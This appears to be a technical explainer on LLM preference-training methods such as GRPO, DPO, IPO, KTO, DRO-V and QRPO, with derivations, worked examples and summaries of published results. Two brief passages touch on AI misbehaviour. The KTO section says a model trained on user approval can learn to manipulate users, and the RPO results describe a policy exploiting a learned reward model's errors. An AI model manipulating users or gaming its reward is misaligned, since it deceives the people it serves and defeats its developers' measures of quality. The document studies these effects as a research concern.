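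A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in answer i gets this advantage. If one of four answers is right, the right answer gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Without the division, they would get +0.75 and −0.25, the same as in the PPO worked example. RLOO would give +1 and −0.33, which are 4/3 times the undivided values.

The division changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of 64 answers, the size DeepSeek used, a right answer gets an advantage of 7.9 if it is the only one and 1 if half the answers are right. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division to remove this bias. But Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard problem may be exactly what the model should learn from.

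GRPO keeps PPO's sampling from a recent policy, its probability ratios and its clipping. It differs in how it calculates the advantage, and standard GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, though *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the advantage as the only difference. Clipping doesn't always have an effect. DeepSeek took only one gradient step per batch, so its ratios were all 1 when it updated the policy, and none were clipped.

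When the reward is a single final score, GRPO can't distinguish good tokens from bad ones within an answer. In the three-token example, PPO with λ = 1 gives the tokens advantages of 0.75, 0.40 and 0.50, while GRPO would give all three the same advantage. GRPO also can't learn from one answer per prompt, or from a group whose rewards are identical. With four answers per group and a 25% success rate, about 32% of groups have identical rewards.

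GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how much a rare token's probability can rise in one round. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops it, but a token at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, even if it begins the key step of a proof. Lambert describes two newer methods that handle clipping differently. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole answer, and clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) caps the ratio but lets every token contribute to the gradient. Both came from developers of very large models, in which the ratios for single tokens can be unstable.

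Most open-source developers dropped the value model after DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, its 2025 reasoning model. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that was right, using more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods had the same objective, so they differed only in how they estimated advantages. Which one did better depended on batch size, the number of answers per update. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO was level or ahead with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, in which the model typed commands into a terminal over dozens of turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048.

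This makes sense because averaging over a large batch removes noise that the value model would otherwise have to remove, but doesn't reduce the value model's bias. Wei and colleagues gave PPO some help by showing its value model reference solutions or grading tests that the policy couldn't see. They also ran each terminal experiment only once. Still, the results fit with those of Ahmadian and colleagues, since at large batch sizes PPO did best when it relied only lightly on the value model's intermediate forecasts.

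## How does DPO learn from pairs of answers without a reward model?

DPO trains the policy directly on the same kind of preference pairs that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model. It needs no separate reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can lead to the same ideal policy as training a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that the paper came out when many groups were struggling to build open versions of OpenAI's pipeline. They needed several more months to find data and settings that worked, and DPO then spread quickly.

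### The Bradley-Terry model

A preference label shows which answer is better but not by how much, so learning a reward from labels requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers y_1 to y_2, and σ is the logistic function from the reward-model loss. Rewards in this model work like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In the worked example, R has a reward of 1 and W1 has a reward of 0, so raters should prefer R to W1 in σ(1) ≈ 73.1% of comparisons. W1 and W2 have equal rewards, so raters should split evenly between them.

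### Deriving the loss

Recall that the reward equals β · ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus β · ln Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the second term cancels:

r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) = β · ln(π*(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x)) − β · ln(π*(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x))

This removes the sum over every possible answer. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains only two language models. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, π, and minimises the negative log-probability of the labels, averaged over all pairs:

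L = −ln σ(β · ln(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · ln(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

As before, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other one. The loss for each pair requires just four numbers, the probability of each answer under each model. Lambert's code for the loss is four lines long.

This is the reward-model loss with β · ln(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward, and their subtitle describes the language model as "secretly a reward model". In the worked example, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 has these implicit rewards:

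| Answer | True reward | π_ref | π* | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0.25 | 0.711 | 0.523 |
| W1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.173 | −0.477 |
| W2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.116 | −0.477 |

The implicit rewards of R and W1 differ by 1, just as their true rewards do. Every implicit reward is lower than the true one by β · ln Z, which is 0.477 here. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift doesn't change the ideal policy, so DPO can safely leave the constant out. Leaving it out does mean that implicit rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale.

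### What an update does

Write r̂ for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇ln π(y_w|x) − ∇ln π(y_l|x))

The last bracket combines an SFT step towards the preferred answer with a step away from the other one. The σ term sets the size of the update. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the policy equals the reference model and all implicit rewards are zero. It approaches 1 when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weight.

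The weight also explains why training can settle at the ideal policy instead of pushing R up forever. Suppose raters prefer R to W1 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons. At the ideal policy, each of those 731 pairs has a weight of 0.269, and each of the 269 pairs that favour W1 has a weight of 0.731. The weights in each group add up to about 197, and the groups push in opposite directions, so they cancel. The average loss on these pairs has fallen from 0.693 to 0.582, and it can't fall further because the remaining loss comes from disagreement among the raters.

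### When does DPO match reward-model training?

The usual argument for equivalence assumes that the policy can represent the ideal distribution, that the data cover the possible answers, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each assumption can fail in practice, with different consequences.

A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible answers, so it can't set each answer's probability independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can express, and that "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the probability of A therefore always lowers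 the probability of B, the best answer.

At θ = 0, all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1. If β = 1 and nearly all the pairs compare A with C, DPO fits them by raising θ to about 1, which raises A's probability to 0.665 and lowers B's to 0.090. The average reward falls to 0.845. If nearly all the pairs compare A with B instead, θ falls to about −0.5 and B becomes the most likely answer. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would also favour B, whichever pairs were most common.

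Neither more data nor a broader starting policy would fix this, since the example already assumes unlimited labels and equal starting probabilities. But the comparison makes the two-stage route look better than it would in practice, because a real reward model is also a network of limited size that can learn the wrong reward.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty steers these numbers towards reward changes that wouldn't alter the best policy the network can express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%.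 These results are better evidence that the method works than that the diagnosis is correct, because thousands of extra adjustable numbers could help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

DPO can also fail when the pairs leave out some answers. If the worked example's pairs compare only R and W1, DPO fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 4.1 to 1 but doesn't constrain W2. The ideal policy therefore has the same loss as one that gives W2 a probability of 0.90, R 0.08 and W1 0.02, even though the second policy makes the right answer less likely than it was before training. A reward model has no labels for W2 either, but it must still give W2 a score, and for any set of scores the shared objective has exactly one best policy. To limit this problem, Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. When an existing dataset came from a model that is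 unavailable, they first fine-tune on the preferred answers, which brings the reference model closer to the data.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and reward-model training have the same optimum even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that a set of finite rewards minimises the reward-model loss. However, neither method can represent such preferences exactly.

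Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. For any three answers, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must therefore sum to zero. Circular preferences break this rule, but consistently ordered ones can too. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73.1% of the time. The log-odds are then 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. With equal numbers of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts about 66% for the first two comparisons and 80% for the last, so it ranks the answers correctly but gets all three percentages wrong. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't remove this kind of error, as long as the preferences and the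 model's predictions stay away from 0 and 1. By contrast, the problem that Gopalan and colleagues describe should shrink as the policy becomes more flexible.

### Labels that always point one way, and IPO

If every rater prefers R to W1, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap. DPO's loss is 0.313 when the gap in implicit rewards is 1, 0.007 when it is 5 and 0.00005 when it is 10. Because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, the probability of W1 approaches zero whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty no longer constrains the policy.

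Real data often look unanimous even when raters disagree. If 80% of raters would prefer one answer, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that reward models partly avoid this problem because they fit the data imperfectly. Developers regularise them, which keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still works in the next stage. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this safeguard.

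Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. Its reward is the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the model that generated the data. That probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always matters. The loss on each pair is

L_IPO = (ln(π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)) − ln(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))²

The squared loss sets a target for the margin and penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short. This table gives the probability of R in the worked example after a perfect fit, assuming the data include every pair and raters split evenly between W1 and W2.

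| Labels on pairs that include R | β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R preferred 73.1% of the time | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.346 |
| R always preferred | 0.5 | Tends to 1 | 0.475 |
| R always preferred | 2 | Tends to 1 | 0.300 |

In the first row, the same β holds IPO's policy closer to the reference model because IPO's reward is on a different scale, not because IPO is failing.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems without a language model. In one problem, 1,000 answers were equally good and the labels were 1,000 random preferences, so the correct policy was uniform. DPO put nearly all its probability on a few answers that had happened to win, even with a large β, while IPO stayed close to uniform when β was large.

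DPO can do better than this analysis suggests. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to continue film reviews favourably, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive continuation in each pair. The classifier would always pick the same continuation from a given pair, yet DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model, beating even PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Training stopped long before any margin became infinite, and a network that has to fit many pairs at once can't maximise the margin on each one.

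IPO also does not solve the problem of missing data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two answers but not how far either moves from the reference model. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which one of three answers is missing from the data and infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

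### What a separate reward model adds

A reward model can estimate how much better one answer is than another, and it can score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, tested how much each of these abilities helps. Their method, RPO, trains the policy so that the gap between two answers' implicit rewards matches the gap between their explicit scores. In RPO's terms, DPO sets an infinite target gap for every pair, and IPO sets a target of one half.

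The researchers treated the scores of a large NVIDIA reward model as the true measure of quality, which let them measure success directly. The reward model labelled pairs of answers from fine-tuned Llama 3 models, and the table gives each method's win rate against the model it started from.

| Method | Source of scores | Win rate, 8B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | None, only labels | 70.5% | 81.7% |
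| RPO, offline | The judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, online | The judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RPO, online | A reward model trained on the pairs | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Knowing the size of each gap didn't help on a fixed set of pairs. The judge helped when it scored new answers during training, but training with a reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO did much worse than DPO. As training continued, the learned model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, so the policy was exploiting the learned model's errors. Sun and colleagues describe their reward-model training as naive, and a better reward model might well have matched DPO.

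These results favour DPO when the only feedback is a fixed set of human preferences, and scoring new answers when a reliable judge or automatic check is available. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls DPO's restriction to preference data its main downside, since policy-gradient methods can use any reward.

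## How do KTO and direct reward optimisation learn from single rated answers?

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt because the partition function, Z, cancels only in the difference between two implicit rewards. But most feedback doesn't come in pairs. A user can rate one answer with a click, whereas a preference pair needs a second answer and someone willing to read both. Automatic checks also rate answers one at a time, for example by counting how many tests a program passes. However, a model trained on users' approval can also learn to manipulate those users.

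KTO trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, while DRO trains on single answers with numerical scores. Neither has a second answer to cancel Z, and their developers disagree mainly about how to handle Z without one.

### From gambles to answers

KTO is based on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. Suppose a gamble wins $100 with 80% probability and loses $100 otherwise. Its average payoff is $60, yet most people would take far less than $60 in cash to skip it, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out. Prospect theory accounts for this with a value function, which converts an outcome z into the value a person places on it:

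v(z) = (z − z_0)^α if z is at least z_0

v(z) = −λ · (z_0 − z)^α if z is below z_0

The reference point, z_0, separates gains from losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median participant had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, so each extra dollar mattered a little less than the one before, and a loss hurt more than twice as much as an equal gain pleased. With those numbers and a reference point of zero, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 therefore has an average value of 20.1, the same as receiving about $30 for certain.

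Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply this to language models in *KTO*. They had found that a simplified, offline version of PPO did as well as DPO on all but their largest model, even though its rewards were just +1 for preferred answers and −1 for the others. That suggested that a good/bad label might be enough, given the right loss.

In KTO, the outcome is the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference model:

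h(x, y) = ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

A desirable answer should end up with a log-ratio above the reference point and an undesirable one with a log-ratio below it. The loss on one answer is

L = λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (h(x, y) − z_0))) if the answer is desirable

L = λ_U · (1 − σ(β · (z_0 − h(x, y)))) if it is undesirable

The logistic function, σ, replaces the power function because the exponent α made training numerically unstable. It keeps the general shape, flattening for large gains and large losses, and β sets how quickly it flattens. At the start of training, the log-ratios and z_0 are zero, so each answer's loss is half its weight.

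The weights λ_D and λ_U replace λ and are both 1 by default. To handle imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the desirable answers' total weight is 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. For example, with one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U set to 1, λ_D would be 10 to 15.

### The reference point

In theory, z_0 is KL(π ‖ π_ref) for the given prompt, which is the average log-ratio over answers from the current policy. An answer therefore counts as a gain if its log-ratio is higher than that average.

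Computing this would require sampling from the policy during training, which KTO is meant to avoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate one z_0 for each small batch, using mismatched prompts and answers. In a batch of three, they compute the log-ratio of the second answer given the first prompt, the third answer given the second prompt and the first answer given the third prompt. They average the results and replace a negative average with zero. Log-ratios for answers paired with their own prompts would be a poor guide, because people often chose those answers for being especially good or bad. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but argue that people's reference points are also biased, towards whatever those people have rated recently.

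"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" argues that z_0 helps because crudely raising the probability of desirable answers also raises the KL divergence, so the model makes no progress until it learns what makes those answers desirable. This is only partly convincing, because training treats z_0 as a constant when computing the gradient. z_0 therefore only changes how much each example counts and never pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

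### What a KTO update does

With u = β · (h − z_0), a desirable answer gets an SFT step with weight λ_D · β · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), and an undesirable answer gets a step in the opposite direction with λ_U in place of λ_D. The table compares KTO's weight for a desirable answer with DPO's weight for a pair whose implicit rewards differ by the same amount, leaving out λ and β.

| u, or DPO's margin | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
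|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| DPO | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO both give little weight to examples that the model already gets right. They differ on the left of the table, where the model strongly disagrees with the label. DPO gives those examples the most weight, while KTO nearly ignores them. Ignoring them helps when the label is wrong, as many are in user feedback, but hurts when the label is correct and the example is just hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore warn that KTO may underfit, and suggest a smaller β and more passes over the data.

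The symmetry of KTO's weights also means that it learns whether most users like or dislike an answer, but not how large the majority is. Suppose 60% of users like an answer and 40% dislike it. With λ_D = λ_U, a like and a dislike have equal weight whatever the value of u, so the likes outweigh the dislikes and the answer's own examples keep pushing its probability up. But in DPO, disagreement between raters eventually balances the two sides, as it did with the 731 and 269 comparisons in the last section. If the labels in the worked example are always correct, a long enough run of KTO tends towards a policy that always answers R, whatever the value of β, and so overshoots the ideal policy.

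Ethayarajh and colleagues present the majority rule as an advantage. They prove that when raters disagree, the optimal DPO policy can still favour the answer most of them disliked, while a KTO update makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. But DPO also makes the majority's choice relatively more likely than it was before training. If the reference model strongly preferred the other answer, DPO may still favour that answer, which is the intended effect of a KL penalty.

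### How much of this is psychology?

KTO takes less from prospect theory than its name suggests. It keeps only a reference point and a curve that flattens at both ends. The default weights remove loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, and the recommended range leans towards giving gains more weight. For tasks such as avoiding toxic text, though, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving losses more weight.

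They tested both by changing the loss and retraining Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. The scores are for GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO with one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO without z_0 | 49.5% | 49.0% |
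| KTO with ln σ in place of σ | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO with a straight line in place of σ | 42.0% | 6.1% |

The reference point helps, but the curve matters much more. When the curve is ln σ, as in DPO, examples the model gets badly wrong keep a large weight, and most of KTO's lead over DPO disappears. This fits the idea that KTO gains by ignoring mislabelled data. The labels here were probably noisy, because UltraFeedback consists of preferences and the researchers labelled every preferred answer desirable and every other answer undesirable, even though the better of two answers can still be bad. The fourth row is the closest to real thumbs-up data, because the model saw only one answer to each prompt.

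KTO leaves out prospect theory's claim that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues approximate this effect by clipping each token's probability ratio before it enters the loss. They also replace the reference model with a recent version of the policy every few steps. On a fixed dataset, their version of KTO did about as well as KTO trained on fresh samples. But most of the improvement in their ablation came from updating the reference model, which could help for reasons unrelated to human perception. They acknowledge that a theory of monetary gambles may not apply to text.

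KTO is still useful despite these limitations. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses it as a starting point for making reasoning models more factual because KTO's labels don't require paired answers.

### DRO: fitting the reward by least squares

DRO stays closer to the shared objective. Write V*(x) for β · ln Z(x). The rearranged solution from the first section is then

r(x, y) − V*(x) = β · ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

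The reward and the reference model are known, while V* and π* are not. Richemond and colleagues train one network for each, a value function V and a policy π, by minimising the squared difference between the two sides:

L(π, V) = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − V(x) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))²]

The average is over the prompts and answers in the dataset, whoever wrote them. In the worked example, V* is 0.477, so the left-hand side is 0.523 for R and −0.477 for W1 and W2. These equal the implicit rewards of the ideal policy, so its loss is zero.

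Richemond and colleagues prove that (π*, V*) is the only pair with the lowest possible loss, provided that the data cover every answer the reference model can produce and no others. A loss of zero means that π equals π_ref · exp(r/β) / exp(V/β) for every one of those answers. Since π's probabilities must add up to one, V must equal β · ln Z. The method can therefore learn V without calculating Z, the sum over all possible answers.

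The coverage condition is strict. If the data for the worked example contain R and W1 but not W2, the loss can also reach zero without R becoming more likely than it was before training. This happens when V is 1 and R, W1 and W2 have probabilities of 0.25, 0.061 and 0.689. DPO has the same weakness when the data leave out an answer.

With only one answer per prompt, a sufficiently flexible value network could memorise each reward, setting V(x) = r(x, y) for every prompt in the data. The loss would then be zero with the policy still identical to the reference model, so the policy would learn nothing. DRO avoids this only if the value network learns what reward to expect from each kind of prompt instead of memorising the rewards for individual prompts.

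### DRO-V, step by step

The practical algorithm is called DRO-V. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, answers and rewards from the fixed dataset.
2. Compute the error on each answer, δ = r(x, y) − V(x) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).
3. Update the value network, moving V(x) up where δ is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Update the policy in the direction δ · ∇ln π(y|x), which makes an answer more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

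The exact gradient for the policy has an extra factor of β, which Richemond and colleagues remove because training worked better without it.

At first the policy equals the reference model, so the log-ratio is zero. If the data came from the reference model, the best V for the worked example is the average reward, 0.25. The errors are then +0.75 for R and −0.25 for the wrong answers, the same as PPO's advantages. As R becomes more likely, its log-ratio grows and its error shrinks. V rises to 0.477, and by then every error is zero.

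DRO-V needs no sampling or reward model, but it does need the value network. When Richemond and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function, DRO-V's win rate against the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%.

### Why V is more than a baseline

In PPO, subtracting V from the reward only reduces noise, because the average of ∇ln π over the policy's own answers is zero. The probabilities add up to one, so they can't all rise together. DRO's answers don't come from the policy being trained, so their average generally isn't zero.

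Suppose a stronger model wrote the answers in the worked example, and 60% of them are R, 20% are W1 and 20% are W2. The policy still gives R a probability of 0.25. The average push on R's logit is 0.450 if V is zero, 0.363 if V is 0.25 and 0.283 if V is 0.477. If the policy had written the answers itself, the average push would be 0.1875 for all three values of V.

V sets how good an answer must be to become more likely. If V were fixed at zero, the squared error for each answer would be smallest when its probability equalled π_ref · exp(r/β). No policy can match all of these values in the worked example, because they add up to 2.597 and probabilities must add up to 1.

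Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from an inaccurate V. If the policy trains against a fixed V, the error in ln π(y|x) is at most

(2/β) · max |(V^π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

where the maximum is over answers, V^π is the best value function for the resulting policy and μ is the distribution that the data came from. If μ equals π, the second factor is zero and errors in V do no harm. This is the on-policy case, in which V really is just a baseline. The further the policy is from the data, the more accurate V has to be.

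### DRO-V against KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback using T5, an older family of Google models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They used PaLM 2, another Google model, to judge pairs of answers to 5,000 test prompts.

| Comparison | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V beats SFT | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO beats SFT | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V beats KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

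The comparison used a tuned β for KTO but kept β at 1.0 for DRO-V. At 770M parameters, even with its worst setting, β = 0.1, DRO-V beat the SFT model more often (70.5% of the time) than KTO did with its best setting.

However, the comparison may favour DRO-V, which trained on more information than KTO. UltraFeedback's ratings are numerical, but KTO needs binary labels, so the researchers called an answer desirable if its reward was above the average for its batch. The same answer could therefore be desirable in one batch and undesirable in another, and a decent answer to a hard prompt could be labelled undesirable because mediocre answers to easy prompts scored higher. Real thumbs-up data would remove DRO-V's advantage in information and might well narrow the gap.

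KTO's tuning was also limited. Its best β was 5.0, the highest of the three values tried, so a higher one might have worked better. The learning rate stayed at its default, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. The gap was also already smaller at 3B than at 770M. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) report in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that DRO had no open implementation as of 2025. This makes it harder for others to check the comparison.

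### The dispute over the partition function

Richemond and colleagues argue that KTO's results are weaker because it in effect treats Z as the same for every prompt in a batch.

This is true of KTO in practice but not in theory. For the ideal policy, an answer's implicit reward is its true reward minus β · ln Z. The average implicit reward for the same prompt also contains −β · ln Z. If z_0 were the true KL divergence for each prompt, subtracting it would cancel Z, just as subtracting the second answer's implicit reward does in DPO. But KTO uses one z_0 for the whole batch, so differences in Z between prompts remain.

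For example, the reference model might get an easy problem right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time, with β = 0.5.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| True V* | 0.955 | 0.247 |
| r − V* for a right answer | 0.045 | 0.753 |
| r − V for a right answer, using the average V of 0.601 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Ideal probability of a right answer | 0.985 | 0.451 |
| Probability implied by the average V | 2.00 | 0.222 |

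A right answer to the hard problem should get a large boost in probability, and a right answer to the easy one should get almost none. A constant V gives both the same boost, which is too small for the hard problem and impossible for the easy one.

Richemond and colleagues trained a version of DRO-V with one value for the whole batch instead of one for each prompt. In shorter runs at 770M parameters, its win rate against the SFT model was 72.1%, compared with 76.6% for the version with per-prompt values.

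That result is about DRO, and the same mistake should harm KTO less. A wrong V can reverse the direction of a DRO update, whereas a wrong z_0 only changes the size of a KTO update, because the label fixes its direction. Removing z_0 altogether lowered KTO's scores by about 4 points on each of the two benchmarks above. KTO's simplification probably explains only part of DRO-V's lead.

The dispute would be unnecessary if each prompt had more than one rated answer. With two, DRO can compare their rewards, which cancels V and makes the loss closely related to IPO's. Sun and colleagues show that suitable losses also cancel Z for any larger number of answers.

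### QRPO: choosing a reward for which Z is known

Matrenok and colleagues offer a third solution, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). It begins with the observation that Z depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed:

Z(x) = E[exp(r(x, y)/β)], averaging over answers y drawn from π_ref

Sampling some answers, scoring them and taking the average is impractical because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, excellent answers, which a small sample will miss. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples per prompt.

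QRPO therefore replaces the reward with its quantile, q, which is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. An answer that matches or beats 90% of them has a q of 0.9. If the original rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and Z becomes a simple integral:

Z = ∫ exp(q/β) dq from 0 to 1 = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

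The loss is the same as DRO's, with q in place of r and the known constant β · ln Z in place of V:

L = E[(q(x, y) − β · ln Z − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))²]

At β = 0.1, the constant is 0.77, so only answers in the top 23% should become more likely than under the reference model. An answer with q = 0.9 should become 3.7 times as likely, and a median answer about one-fifteenth as likely.

QRPO thus uses the same Z for every prompt. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for doing this, but in QRPO the shared Z is exact because the method replaces each reward with its quantile. This discards information about how much better one answer is than the next, since a quantile only shows how an answer ranks.

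| Method | What happens to Z | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Cancels between two answers | Preference pairs |
| KTO | One reference point per batch takes its place | Single labels |
| DRO-V | A second network learns it for each prompt | Single scores |
| QRPO | A formula gives it exactly | Single scores, plus scored samples from the reference model |

The last requirement is a serious limitation for user feedback. QRPO needs scores for new answers to each prompt before training starts, and the users who clicked thumbs-up are no longer available to rate them. QRPO suits developers who have a reward model or an automatic check.

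Right-or-wrong rewards are also a problem because they aren't continuous. In the worked example, R has a quantile of 1 and both wrong answers have a quantile of 0.75, since three quarters of the reference model's answers are wrong. At β = 0.5, the true Z is then 5.21, but the formula gives 3.19. Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating Z from samples here, which is much easier when there are only a few possible rewards. The smaller gap between right and wrong also lowers the ideal policy's probability of R from 0.711 to 0.355.

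### QRPO's results

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which all train on pairs of answers. They trained 225 models with each method. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and adjusts for answer length. REBEL fits the difference between two answers' rewards by least squares. The first four rows show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers. The last row shows the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

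| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO came first or tied for first every time, but it never beat the best of the other three methods by more than 2.8 points. Matrenok and colleagues attribute its results to the extra information in absolute rewards. That explanation fits LeetCode, where a program can pass some of its tests, better than it fits Magpie-Air. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used a single reference answer per prompt, so its estimate of q was a yes-or-no label, 1 if an answer was at least as good as that one sample from the reference model and 0 if it was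 not.

The best chat results also came from very small values of β, such as 0.0003. At that value, only the top 0.24% of the reference model's answers should become more likely, so training consists almost entirely of making answers less likely and relying on the network to shift the probability to better ones. Matrenok and colleagues saw such runs improve quickly and then decline sharply, and advise against them for models that must do many different tasks.

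The QRPO paper did not test DRO or KTO, the two methods closest to QRPO. It excluded DRO because training a policy and a value function together gives up the simplicity QRPO was meant to have, and because there was no open implementation to test. It excluded KTO because KTO departs too far from the shared objective, and because the SimPO paper had reported that KTO was weaker than DPO and SimPO on similar benchmarks. That finding conflicts with the results of Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which KTO matched or beat DPO, and a direct test would have been more informative than either. QRPO's results show that single scores can compete with pairs when a good scorer is available, but they don't show whether computing Z exactly works better than learning it.

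## What does distributionally robust optimisation add?

DPO, KTO and DRO all minimise an average loss over the training data. A low average suggests the model will serve its users well only if they resemble the people who supplied the feedback, and often they don't. A company might collect preferences in one country and release the model in many others, or train on last year's ratings after tastes have changed. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Xu, Vemuri and colleagues call this a preference shift. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against such shifts by minimising the worst average loss over a range of plausible datasets. Researchers have mostly applied it to DPO.

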